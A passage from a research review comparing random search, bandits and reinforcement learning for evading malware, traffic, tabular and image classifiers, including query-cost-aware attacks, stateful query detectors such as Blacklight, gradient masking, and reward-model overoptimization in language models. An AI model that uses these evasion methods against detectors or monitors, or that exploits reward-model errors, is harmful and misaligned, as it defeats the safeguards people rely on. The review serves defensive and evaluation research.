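A new arm therefore gets a fair trial, and a bad one soon stops being chosen without a preset rule for dropping it.

The bandit's list of arms resembles a set of mined rules. Each arm is a change that a person can read and apply to a new file, and its record of successes and failures works like a rule's confidence. But the bandit builds the list during the attack and records only how often each change has worked, not which files it works on.

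The bandit got 97.7% of the files past a neural network that reads raw bytes and 74.4% past a decision-tree detector. Song and colleagues also tested random choice and a tree search that plans whole sequences, both using the same operations as the bandit. The bandit beat both by a wide margin, while the tree search barely improved on random choice. Better operations therefore can't explain the bandit's lead. But the bandit made all three changes at once, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

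It may also understate how many queries the bandit needs, because testing which operations mattered takes extra queries that the published algorithm doesn't count towards its limit on attempts.

### Tests on antivirus products

Song and colleagues also tried 1,000 files on three commercial antivirus products. The bandit beat random choice by 8 to 9% on two of them. On the third, it succeeded faster at first, but random choice caught up. The bandit's final success rates were between 32% and 48%.

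These rates cover only static detection, which examines a file without running it. When Song and colleagues ran 30 altered ransomware files that had evaded static detection, two of the products blocked them. The third let them encrypt the test machine's files, although its online version detected all 30.

Training an agent against one detector can be worse than no training when the real target is different. Kozák, Jureček and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, trained an agent that evaded a decision-tree detector on 53.8% of files. Against leading antivirus programs, the same agent's evasion rate averaged 2.3%, compared with 11.7% for random choice.

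Anderson and colleagues saw a similar pattern on VirusTotal, a website that checks files with about 65 antivirus engines. On the general mix, the median number of engines that flagged a file fell from 54 to 26 after the agent's changes and to 16 after random ones. Random changes also left fewer detections on ransomware and Virut, but not on BrowseFox. Perhaps an agent keeps repeating whatever fools its training target, while random choice tries a wider variety of changes, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

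### Whether the changed files still worked

Anderson and colleagues chose operations that were supposed to keep a program working, but when they ran ten altered files from the general mix, two failed. Because the sample is so small, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

Song and colleagues later tested the earlier tool's operations more thoroughly by applying them one at a time to 50 malware files and comparing each program's behaviour before and after. Of the 253 altered files, 160 (63%) no longer behaved like the original. After the team rewrote the operations, only 8 of 225 files (4%) failed the same test. Their method also checks each finished file and starts again if its behaviour has changed.

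Many of the earlier successes may therefore have been broken files. If 63% of the successes on the general mix were broken, the agent's real success rate would be about 9% instead of 24%. The estimate is rough because the share of broken files varied greatly between operations. Random choice used the same operations, so the broken files cast more doubt on the success rates than on the tie between the two searches.

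Faulty editing also makes it harder to judge whether retraining has improved a detector. Anderson and colleagues added 1,543 altered ransomware files to the detector's training data, and the agent's success rate on unseen ransomware fell from 12% to 8%. But the editing software had left recognisable traces in the altered files, so the retrained detector may have learned to detect those traces instead of the malware. The test also used the old agent, and one trained against the new detector might have done better.

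### A policy that beats the bandit

McFadden and colleagues compared ten attacks on Android malware detectors, nearly all of which used the same operations. Each attack could make 20 queries per file and received only labels. At each step, their agent, REPLICANT, chooses whether to query the detector or make another change first, so it can save queries by making several changes before testing the file. It gains 100 points for success and loses one for every change and every failed query.

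They trained the agent on a stand-in detector of their own, so they sent the target no queries during training. The table's "matched" columns cover stand-ins of the same type as the target but trained on different files. The "all" columns also include stand-ins with a different design, different features or training data from another year.

| Search | Success, matched | Average queries, matched | Success, all | Average queries, all |
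|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 3.6 | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| MEME, an earlier PPO agent | 89.8% | 5.1 | 73.2% | 8.5 |
| Bandit | 85.6% | 6.0 | 71.2% | 9.0 |
| Three deep Q-learning agents | 58.4–63.9% | 10.2–13.8 | 56.6–59.7% | 11.0–12.6 |
| Random choice | 62.6% | 10.0 | 59.4% | 10.4 |

Learning clearly helps here, since REPLICANT beats random choice by 34 percentage points with a matched stand-in and by 19 across all stand-ins. But the older deep Q-learning agents, which estimate the value of each possible action, do about as well as random choice, consistent with the ties on Windows files. The agent's design evidently matters a great deal.

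The amount of training may matter too. REPLICANT trained on 25,000 attempts and the deep Q-learning agents on 1,000 each. But MEME did nearly as well as REPLICANT after 6,144 steps, so more training can't be the whole explanation.

This experiment also shows that a policy can remain useful against a detector it wasn't trained on, which the RL experiments on images left open. When McFadden and colleagues sent the target finished files that had fooled the stand-in, 43.3% fooled it too, compared with 78.8% when the policy could keep changing each file. Part of that gap comes from the extra attempts, since a finished file gets only one query. On average, the policy's success rate passed that of the finished files within three queries.

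The high rates depend on two design choices. First, McFadden and colleagues tested only malware that every detector had caught before any change, although the detectors trained on 2021 data missed an average of 64% of the following year's malware. Second, they calculated how each operation would change the detector's features instead of building and running every altered app. Their operations only add material, which should preserve an app's behaviour, but the failures on Windows files show why this needs testing.

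They also studied retraining, using a version of the agent with full access to the detector. After 15 rounds of retraining against half of the operations, the agent succeeded on only 8.7% of files. When it could use all the operations, its success rate rose to 91.3%. Retraining had protected the detectors mainly against the changes included in it.

A comparison with random choice is valuable because RL experiments in security often have serious faults. In *The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) checked 66 papers for 11 common faults and found an average of 5.8 per paper. These faults can make it impossible to tell whether a gain comes from the learning algorithm or from a simplified test.

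### Network traffic

*PLAA* (2026) trains an agent to attack traffic detectors, rewarding it for evading detection and penalising it if the traffic no longer does what the attacker intended. A penalty makes such failures less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also use this kind of penalty in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*. Their agent chooses where to change the traffic, and a separate model fills in values typical of ordinary traffic. The agent learns only from whether the detector blocked the changed traffic.

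Averaged over 12 kinds of malicious traffic, the agent succeeded 92–99% of the time against six detectors, while random changes to the timing succeeded 11–22% of the time. Adding random packets raised the random success rate to 39–53%. But neither random method used the detectors' outputs, so both are closer to blind sampling than to random search. They also lacked the model of ordinary traffic, which was trained on more than a million examples. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the agent's advantage comes from RL.

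Training usually took 1,000 to 2,000 queries, far fewer than the 50,000 in the first Windows experiment. Against one detector, the agent reached 70% of its final success rate after 500 queries and 89% after 1,000. The model of ordinary traffic probably helps, because the agent doesn't have to learn what normal values look like.

An older RL attack in the same comparison came close to the new agent on several detectors. But it had no firm limits on its changes, and in some tests it produced packets with illegal sizes, so Liu and colleagues recorded no success rate for those tests.

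### Records in tables

Attacks on image classifiers can often be adapted to tables of records. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, found that 13 of 19 gradient attacks on such data were adapted from image attacks. Attacks that don't use gradients mostly use hand-written rules or general-purpose search methods.

The constraints themselves may make classifiers harder to fool. *CaFA* (2025) reports that an earlier team reached this conclusion after its attacks, which enforced database constraints, had low success rates. Newer attacks are designed to succeed despite the constraints. One attack in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) first follows the gradient, repairing the record after each step, and then runs a slower but more effective evolutionary search.

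*URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares several searches that used the same changes to the input. Five of the targets were classifiers that approve or reject mortgage applications, and the sixth recognises domain names generated by malware. The table gives the searches' success rates.

| Target | Blind random | Lookup table | RL | Simulated annealing | Trying every next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
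| Decision tree | 38% | 89% | 81% | 97% | 92% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 14% | 26% | 52% | 57% | 58% |
| Logistic regression | 34% | 69% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest | 27% | 70% | 86% | 75% | 100% |
| Neural network | 36% | 94% | 71% | 97% | 100% |
| Domain names | 23% | 45% | 70% | 62% | 85% |

RL beats blind random choice in every case, but simulated annealing beats RL on four of the five mortgage classifiers. Simulated annealing is a random search that uses the classifier's scores and sometimes accepts a worse step, though less often as the search goes on. It had some advantages here, since it could make three changes per application instead of two and had one second for each application, while RL took at most 0.3 seconds.

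The lookup table stores the average effect of each change on 500 training inputs, so it ignores the particular record, much as the bandit ignores the particular file. RL takes the record into account and beat the table on three of the five mortgage classifiers. On domain names, RL also beat simulated annealing, but it had trained on all the test names, so that result doesn't show how well it would do on new ones.

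The mortgage task leaves little for an agent to learn. The searches could change seven entries, each with two to eight possible values. If every value can replace any other, there are 22 possible single changes and 185 pairs of changes. An attacker could test all of these in 207 queries, without any training.

Some of these successes may not be classifier errors. The seven entries include the applicant's race and gender, which shouldn't affect the decision, but also the loan's duration, which reasonably can.

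## What queries cost against deployed systems

The 207 queries that would exhaust the mortgage task take seconds in a laboratory, but a lender would hardly process 207 applications from one person without becoming suspicious. Most of the classifiers discussed so far could be queried for free, with no check on where the queries came from.

Some live services charge for each query. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) note that earlier tests of label-only attacks on commercial services covered only three to five images because of the expense. Other services limit how fast a user can send queries. X allowed each account 2,400 posts a day in 2023. At that rate, the 1.2 million queries the Boundary Attack needed to converge on one image would take 500 days.

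Deployed systems also often don't return scores, and Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that any classifier guarding against abuse would. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) points out that an owner can instead shorten the scores or add noise to them. SimBA, the Square Attack and RIBA can't run in their usual form without scores.

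The owner can also replace the classifier at any time without notice. This hardly matters to a search that finishes within minutes, but if a rate limit stretches the search over weeks, the classifier's decision boundary may move after the search has located it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews of attacks on intrusion detectors for ignoring that modern models keep changing.

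### When some queries cost more than others

A service can also punish users for what they send. Under Meta's rules in 2023, a user's seventh violation brought a one-day ban on posting and the tenth a 30-day ban. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore argue that a plain query count misses much of an attacker's real cost. They call a query "flagged" if the classifier assigns it to a class that the owner wants to block, whatever the input really shows. A puppy photograph that the classifier mistakes for pornography is a flagged query, while a successful adversarial version of a banned picture is not. Their measure of cost is:

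cost = (all queries × base price) + (flagged queries × extra price of a flag)

Suppose a flagged query costs 100 units in total and any other query costs 1.

| | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 500 | 2,000 |
| Flagged queries | 250 (50%) | 100 (5%) |
| Cost of flagged queries | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost of other queries | 250 | 1,900 |
| Total cost | 25,250 | 11,900 |

Search B sends four times as many queries for less than half the cost. It stays cheaper as long as a flagged query costs more than 11 times as much as an unflagged one.

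Debenedetti and colleagues counted both kinds of query for five label-only attacks on ResNet-50, using 500 ImageNet photographs. They treated each photograph's original class as the one the owner wants to block. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reduce the change to an l2 distance of 10 or an l-infinity distance of 8/255.

| Distance | Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
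|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| l2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| l2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| l2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| l-infinity | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| l-infinity | RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Counting only flagged queries narrows some of the gaps between attacks but doesn't change their ranking for either distance. The ranking changes only after Debenedetti and colleagues redesign the attacks.

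They mainly change how an attack finds the class boundary on a line between an unflagged image and the flagged original. Suppose the line has 10,000 possible positions. Binary search, which tests the middle of the remaining stretch each time, needs about 14 queries, about half of which are flagged. Moving one position at a time from the unflagged end triggers only one flag but can take 10,000 queries. A compromise is to take up to 100 large steps and then up to 100 small ones, which triggers two flags. The paper's title refers to a well-known puzzle with the same problem, about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking.

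With the one-position-at-a-time search, OPT needs 686 flagged queries, which moves it from last place among the l2 attacks to first, ahead of the original HopSkipJump. But its unflagged queries rise 352-fold, to roughly 1.7 million. By these figures, the redesigned OPT is cheaper than HopSkipJump only if a flagged query costs over 6,000 times as much as an unflagged one.

The redesign works much better for RayS, a greedy attack that reverses the direction of change in rectangular blocks of pixels. Like a random search, RayS keeps only the changes that help, in this case the reversals that bring the boundary closer. The redesign cuts its flagged queries from 244 to about 103 but raises its unflagged queries from 84 to about 290. This lowers the total cost once a flagged query costs about 1.4 times as much as an unflagged one.

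Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Meta's and X's published rules that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. The ratio falls to 240 if an account on X is assumed to last for either ten flagged posts or one day's quota of 2,400 unflagged ones. The redesigned RayS is worthwhile at any of these ratios, but the redesigned OPT is worthwhile only near the top of the range.

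They also tried RayS on a commercial detector of adult images, using 200 photographs. To reach a visible change of 32/255, the original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. The redesigned attack needed 311 queries, 79 of which were flagged. If the service had suspended accounts after seven flags, the redesigned attack would have needed 12 accounts and the original 25. This penalty is hypothetical, because the service expects such images and charges the same for every query.

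For many of the searches in the earlier sections, counting only flagged queries instead of all queries changes little. The Square Attack, RIBA and the RL Max Loss agent start from the original image and stop at the classifier's first error, so every query except a successful last one is flagged. Whichever of them needs fewer queries, including those used in failed attacks, also triggers fewer flags. Training such an agent directly on a service would be impractical. At seven flags per account, the Max Loss agent's estimated total of roughly 2.5 million training queries would use up about 350,000 accounts.

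A finished rule triggers a flag only when it fails. If it works on a share q of the inputs, it triggers (1 − q)/q flags per success. That is one flag if the rule works half the time and about 32 if it works 3% of the time, so a weak rule can be as easy to detect as a search.

### Adjusting the search to the price

The redesigned attacks give almost no weight to unflagged queries. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, argue that these queries add up. In their example, an attacker on X sends a million unflagged posts and 100 flagged ones during a search. If an account lasts for ten flags and the attacker opens a new one whenever the daily quota runs out, the flagged posts use up 10 accounts and the unflagged ones about 400.

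Their framework works with any ratio between the costs of flagged and unflagged queries. It changes two parts of a label-only attack, the first being the search along a line. If a flagged query costs c times as much as an unflagged one, the search tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the unflagged end. This is binary search when c = 1, and it approaches the search that tests one position at a time as c grows.

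With c = 9, the search tests a point one tenth of the way along the line. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, only one query in ten is flagged, and the average query costs 1.8 units, compared with 5 for binary search. But each answer rules out less of the line on average, so the overall saving is about 23%. With c = 1,000, Salmani and colleagues found that binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as their method.

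The second change is to how an attack works out which way to move. HopSkipJump and similar attacks send random variations of an image on the boundary, and about half of these are flagged. Salmani and colleagues shift the centre of the variations slightly toward the unflagged side. This makes flagged variations rarer, so the method gives each one more weight.

They report most of their savings as smaller changes to the image for the same total cost. The table shows the median l2 distance on ViT-B/32, a transformer, with budgets of 150,000 units at a price ratio of 100 and 250,000 units at a ratio of 1,000.

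| Attack | Ratio 100, original | Ratio 100, adapted | Ratio 1,000, original | Ratio 1,000, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 5.13 | 3.68 | 16.12 | 6.35 |
| HopSkipJump | 4.21 | 2.06 | 22.46 | 10.74 |
| GeoDA | 3.97 | 2.03 | 9.83 | 4.35 |
| CGBA | 2.13 | 1.42 | 9.67 | 5.61 |

The adapted attacks made changes 28% to 61% smaller, but they would not necessarily save the same share of queries at a fixed distance. They also beat the redesigned HopSkipJump of Debenedetti and colleagues, even when only flagged queries counted.

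Salmani and colleagues describe the gains at price ratios of 2 and 5 as incremental. But on this network, with a ratio of 2 and a budget of 10,000 units, the adapted HopSkipJump reduced the distance from 18.3 to 2.7. So small a price difference can hardly explain a nearly sevenfold improvement, so some of the adapted version's advantage probably has another cause.

### Recognising a search by its queries

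A service that compares queries with each other can still detect a search that sends fewer flagged queries. The redesigned attacks may even be easier to spot, since they replace a few hundred flagged queries with many more unflagged ones that look almost identical to each other. Debenedetti and colleagues don't include this kind of monitoring in their cost measure.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that looks for near-copies of earlier queries. It rounds the pixel values to remove tiny differences, cuts the image into short overlapping pieces, converts each piece into a code and keeps a small selection of the codes as the image's fingerprint. If more than half of the codes in a new query's fingerprint match those of any earlier query, Blacklight rejects the new query. It compares queries from all accounts, so it doesn't need to identify the sender.

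Li and colleagues tested it against eight attacks on four image tasks. These are some of their results for ImageNet:

| Attack | How it chooses changes | Average queries without Blacklight | Average queries before first detection | Share of queries detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | at random | 67,356 | 42 | 95.1% |
| HopSkipJump | estimated gradient | 12,402 | 7 | 98.7% |
| Policy-Driven | learned policy | 10,368 | 8 | 99.1% |

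The learned policy was as easy to detect as the hand-designed attack it builds on. Blacklight detected every attack in the main experiment, and when it rejected the detected queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It also detected Sparse-RS, the family of random searches that includes Patch-RS. A version of Blacklight for text detected TextFooler after two queries.

Random search and RL can both be detected because they send many versions of one input. This includes RIBA, although each of its proposals is a new change to the original. An attacker who applies a finished rule once to each of many different inputs avoids this pattern. Mining the rule may still produce it, because the miner tests many paraphrases of the same sentence. If a rule becomes popular and thousands of messages suddenly contain "fr3e", the owner of a spam filter can find the rule with the same frequency counts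 that a rule miner uses.

Honest users send similar images too, which makes it harder for the owner to pick out attacks. Blacklight wrongly rejected 0.37% of a million ImageNet photographs and 1.74% of the frames from a collection of videos. Li and colleagues cite 300 million images a day for Facebook's moderation systems. At 0.37%, Blacklight would wrongly reject about 1.1 million of them every day. Losing one upload is a minor nuisance, but having an account closed over it would be much worse, which is partly why Li and colleagues advise against bans.

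Lee and colleagues try to reduce such mistakes by adding a second test. Their system first groups similar queries, then checks how the classifier's scores change over time. Frames from a surveillance camera may look alike, but nobody chooses them based on earlier scores. In a search, each query depends on earlier answers, which leaves a pattern in the scores. The owner can see this pattern even if the service shows users only labels.

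The system detected up to 100% of the query sequences from four attacks, including SimBA and the Square Attack, and wrongly flagged at most 6% of the harmless sequences. Lee and colleagues reported a 42% false alarm rate for other leading detectors in a test that mixed harmless and hostile queries. These rates apply to whole sequences, so they aren't comparable with Blacklight's rates for single images. Near-perfect results also call for some caution, because researchers have already evaded earlier similarity detectors, including Blacklight.

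### What attackers do in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues conclude from "abundant real-world evidence" that attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems. The team included researchers from Meta and two security companies. The paper presents three case studies prepared with the help of large companies, and its material includes 100 phishing pages designed to evade detection.

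For searches that don't need gradients, the finding about simple tactics is more relevant than the title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly describes blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model, as the most practical attack on network intrusion detectors, which are not designed to answer outsiders' queries.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from phishing, in which a page imitates a well-known site to steal passwords. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) report in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* that some security companies now use classifiers that compare a page's appearance with that of real brands. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran seven such detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages imitating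 270 brands, and most did clearly worse than in their designers' own tests.

Ji and colleagues then examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages had no logo, or showed it in a different colour. One spelled "facebook" in capitals and another font. Others left out the login form that a detector looks for. These tricks work like mined rules, because a phisher can apply the same one to many pages without querying the detector. Some pages also closely resembled legitimate logos or layouts in the features that the detectors compare.

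But the study can't show how the phishers arrived at these designs. The seven detectors were research models that Ji and colleagues had retrained, so the phishers had probably never tested their pages on them. A page without a logo may be a deliberate evasion or just careless work. A person looking at screenshots will also notice a missing logo much more easily than the faint pixel pattern that an optimised search on an image would leave.

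The choice of pages matters too. Ji and colleagues started with 15.7 million reported addresses, of which 6.1 million still worked when their software visited them. They then kept only groups with more than 20 similar screenshots, which removed up to a tenth of the working pages, including any one-off design made for a particular victim.

The most serious gap is that unnoticed attacks go unreported. Suppose criminals launch 1,000 attacks with simple tricks and 100 with an optimised search, and victims or security companies report 90% of the first kind but only 5% of the second. The record would then contain 900 simple attacks and 5 optimised ones, so optimised search would seem to account for 0.6% of attacks when its real share was 9%.

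*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world cases of optimised attacks and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice. Such cases prove that an attack is possible, but not that criminals use it.

The simple tricks also make economic sense, even if optimised search would work, because most phishers can accept that some pages will fail. An attacker with a single valuable target has more reason to run an optimised search, and such attacks would be rare in any large sample.

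The owner of a service can check its query log, which outside researchers can't see, for evidence of attacks. A search leaves a run of nearly identical queries in the log whether or not it succeeds, so a detector like Blacklight could count the attempts made on that service. It would miss searches that the attacker ran on a private copy or a substitute model.

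## Whether the searches find the same weaknesses

A developer who wants to repair a classifier needs to know which errors each kind of search finds. If random search and RL find the same errors, testing with whichever takes less compute is enough. Otherwise, a classifier can pass one test and fail the other. Success rates don't show whether the errors are the same, because two searches that each fool a classifier on half of the images may have fooled it on the same half or on opposite halves.

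### How a defence can hide errors from gradients

The choice of search matters when a defence masks the gradient, which means making the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the classifier's errors. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 10 before classifying an image. Raising a value from 52 to 53 then has no effect, because both become 50. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so it is zero and gives the attacker no direction. Raising the value from 52 to 60 changes the rounded value from 50 to 60. Random search tries changes of this size, so it can still find ones that lower the score.

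Masking can also happen by accident. A classifier converts its raw scores into probabilities, and the usual loss depends on them. If the raw score for "cat" is 5 higher than the score for "dog", "dog" gets a probability of 0.7%. Multiplying all raw scores by 100 doesn't change any labels, but it increases the difference to 500 and reduces the probability of "dog" to about 10⁻²¹⁷. Computers usually store such a small number as zero, and the computed gradient becomes zero too.

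Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this fault in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The defended model classified 81.3% of the images correctly before any attack, and 79.7% under an improved version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that used the ordinary loss. When the same method used a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the model classified only 41.2% correctly.

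*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. A strong warning sign of masking, according to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), is that attacks without access to the gradient succeed where gradient attacks fail. Researchers had begun to treat five common signs of masking as a sufficient test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that these signs don't cover every case.

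### What the Square Attack adds to gradient attacks

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to catch such failures. It combines three gradient attacks with a Square Attack limited to 5,000 queries, and counts an image as fooled if any of the four succeeds. They ran it on 49 defences that involve no randomness. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the defence's designers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. AutoAttack later became the standard measure on a leaderboard of more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

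The Square Attack beat all three gradient attacks on nine of the 49 defences and tied with the best gradient attack on one. At least one gradient attack did better on the other 39. Eight of the nine wins were on handwritten digits, by margins of 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points. The table shows the share of images that four of the defences still classified correctly.

| Defence | Before attack | After best gradient attack | After Square Attack | After all four |
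|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on adversarial inputs, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Same, with extra training data, CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 59.5% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
| Discontinuous classifier, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 32.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Trained on adversarial inputs, digits | 98.5% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

The discontinuous classifier is a clear case of masking. Its scores jump, so the gradient is a poor guide. One gradient attack did not fool it on any image, but the Square Attack, with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, left only 8.0% of a sample of 500 images correctly classified.

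Gradient masking may also explain the wins on digits. Ford and colleagues suggested that a digit classifier trained on adversarial inputs had learned to round pixel values to black or white, which would make its gradient zero over wide ranges. Croce and Hein did not test this explanation.

The last column lets us check whether the attacks fooled the classifier on the same images. On the model with extra training data, the Square Attack succeeded on 2,306 of the 10,000 test images. All four attacks together succeeded on only one more image than the best gradient attack alone, so the Square Attack succeeded on at most one image where this gradient attack failed. On the digit model in the table, however, the Square Attack succeeded on 997 images, and the three gradient attacks together added only six.

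In both cases, one attack found nearly all the images the other found, plus some more. On the discontinuous classifier, the gradient attacks added 194 images that the Square Attack had missed. These counts show only which images are vulnerable. Two attacks can fool a classifier on the same image with quite different changes, and Croce and Hein did not compare the changes.

There is no similar count for random search and RL. The comparison of RIBA with the Square Attack on the hardest images gave average numbers of queries, which can't show whether the two attacks failed on the same images.

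Random search can also miss errors that a gradient attack finds. Some defences add randomness to the classifier, which makes its scores noisy. Against one of them, a gradient attack that averaged 20 gradients per step left 48.8% of the images correctly classified. The Square Attack, which is a random search, left 78.6%, even though it averaged 20 of the classifier's answers for each proposed change. Croce and Hein limited it to 1,000 steps in these tests because the averaging took extra computation, so part of the gap may come from the shorter search.

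### A classifier trained by reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026), Zou, Singelée and colleagues used RL to train the classifier instead of the attacker. They treated each label as an action. During training, the classifier chose a label at random half of the time and otherwise sampled one from its own predicted probabilities. It received a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

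This training made PGD much less effective. On an ordinary classifier, successive steps of the attack pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). On the RL-trained classifier, the similarity was about −0.2, so the steps partly undid each other. The gradient was also about a sixth as large as on the ordinary classifier.

The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that a small convolutional network still classified correctly.

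| Test | Ordinary training | RL training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| Improved PGD from AutoAttack | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Images made to fool the ordinary classifier | 5.8% | 8.3% |

RL training seems to give a large advantage against PGD but almost none in the other tests. Zou and colleagues conclude that the training makes errors harder to find with gradients but doesn't remove them. The PGD budget supports this conclusion. It was an l2 distance of 7, 14 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 in Croce and Hein's tests. Spread evenly, a change of that size shifts every pixel value by 32 of the 255 brightness levels. If a small network withstands changes this large on more than half of the images, it has probably made the attack fail without becoming robust.

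The Square Attack figures may not measure that attack alone. In Zou and colleagues' results, the figures for one gradient attack are identical to those for the attack before it on all four classifiers tested. This would happen if each attack had run only on the images on which the earlier ones had failed. The last row of AutoAttack results would then show the combined result of all four attacks, and the Square Attack would have added only about 2 percentage points to either classifier's error rate.

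The transfer test doesn't have this problem. Images made to fool the ordinary classifier, without using the RL-trained classifier's gradient, cut the RL-trained classifier's accuracy from 88.5% to 8.3%. The two classifiers therefore share many errors, even though PGD finds far fewer of them on one than on the other.

### Sampling and RL against the same reward model

Image experiments rarely have an independent measure of how wrong a classifier's answer is. Research on language models offers a more controlled comparison, using reward models. A reward model is trained on pairs of written answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. It then scores answers, and developers use the scores to improve a language model. Like a classifier, a reward model can be fooled, which here means giving an answer too high a score.

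Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then searched for answers that the small models scored highly and checked them with the large model, treating its scores as correct.

One method was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n is close to blind sampling because no draw depends on an earlier score. The other method was RL with PPO, which changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more common.

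To compare them, Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved from the original language model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers produced after optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, it follows from a short calculation:

1. For any answer, let u be the share of the original model's answers that score lower. For an ordinary draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
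2. The top answer of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n draws can be the top one and the other n − 1 must score lower.
3. The KL divergence is therefore the average of log n + (n − 1) log u. For the top answer, log u averages −1/n.
4. The result is log n − (n − 1)/n.

With 1,000 answers, this gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91. With 60,000, it gives 10.00, so 60 times as many answers add only about four units. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper limit. For example, if a language model always gives the same answer, taking more samples doesn't change its output.

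Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the true score, measured from a starting value of zero:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- RL: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. For instance, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and returns to its starting level at d = 5. The RL curve bends down more gradually because log d grows more slowly than d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

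The fall shows that the reward models' errors are not just noise. If a reward model's score were the true score plus independent noise with the same normal distribution, each point gained on the reward model would still raise the true score by half a point on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to unfamiliar answers, for which the reward model's score is a worse guide to quality. For example, a reward model that has learned that longer answers are better may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

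RL moved much further from the original language model, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same improvement or harm. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard two methods have optimised. When they compared the methods at equal reward-model scores, the results were more alike. RL at first needed a larger rise in reward-model score to reach the same true score, but its true score later peaked higher.

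These similar curves are consistent with both methods exploiting the same errors, but they don't prove it, because Gao and colleagues measured how far the true score fell and didn't examine what the overrated answers had in common.

### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL curve also fits training methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of sampling methods, including best-of-n. But Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that the same analysis allows other shapes under other conditions, including steady improvement and immediate decline. For example, a reward model that adds the same constant to every score still ranks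 all answers correctly, so more sampling can't do harm.

Another example from Wahi, with five possible answers, helps to compare the methods. The reward model scores the rare answers D and E far too highly. RL is represented by a formula for ideal optimisation with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The last two columns are calculated from Wahi's numbers, with both methods at a KL divergence of about 2.7.

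| Answer | Original probability | True score | Reward model's score | Probability, RL stand-in | Probability, best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0% | 0% |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 20% | 13% |
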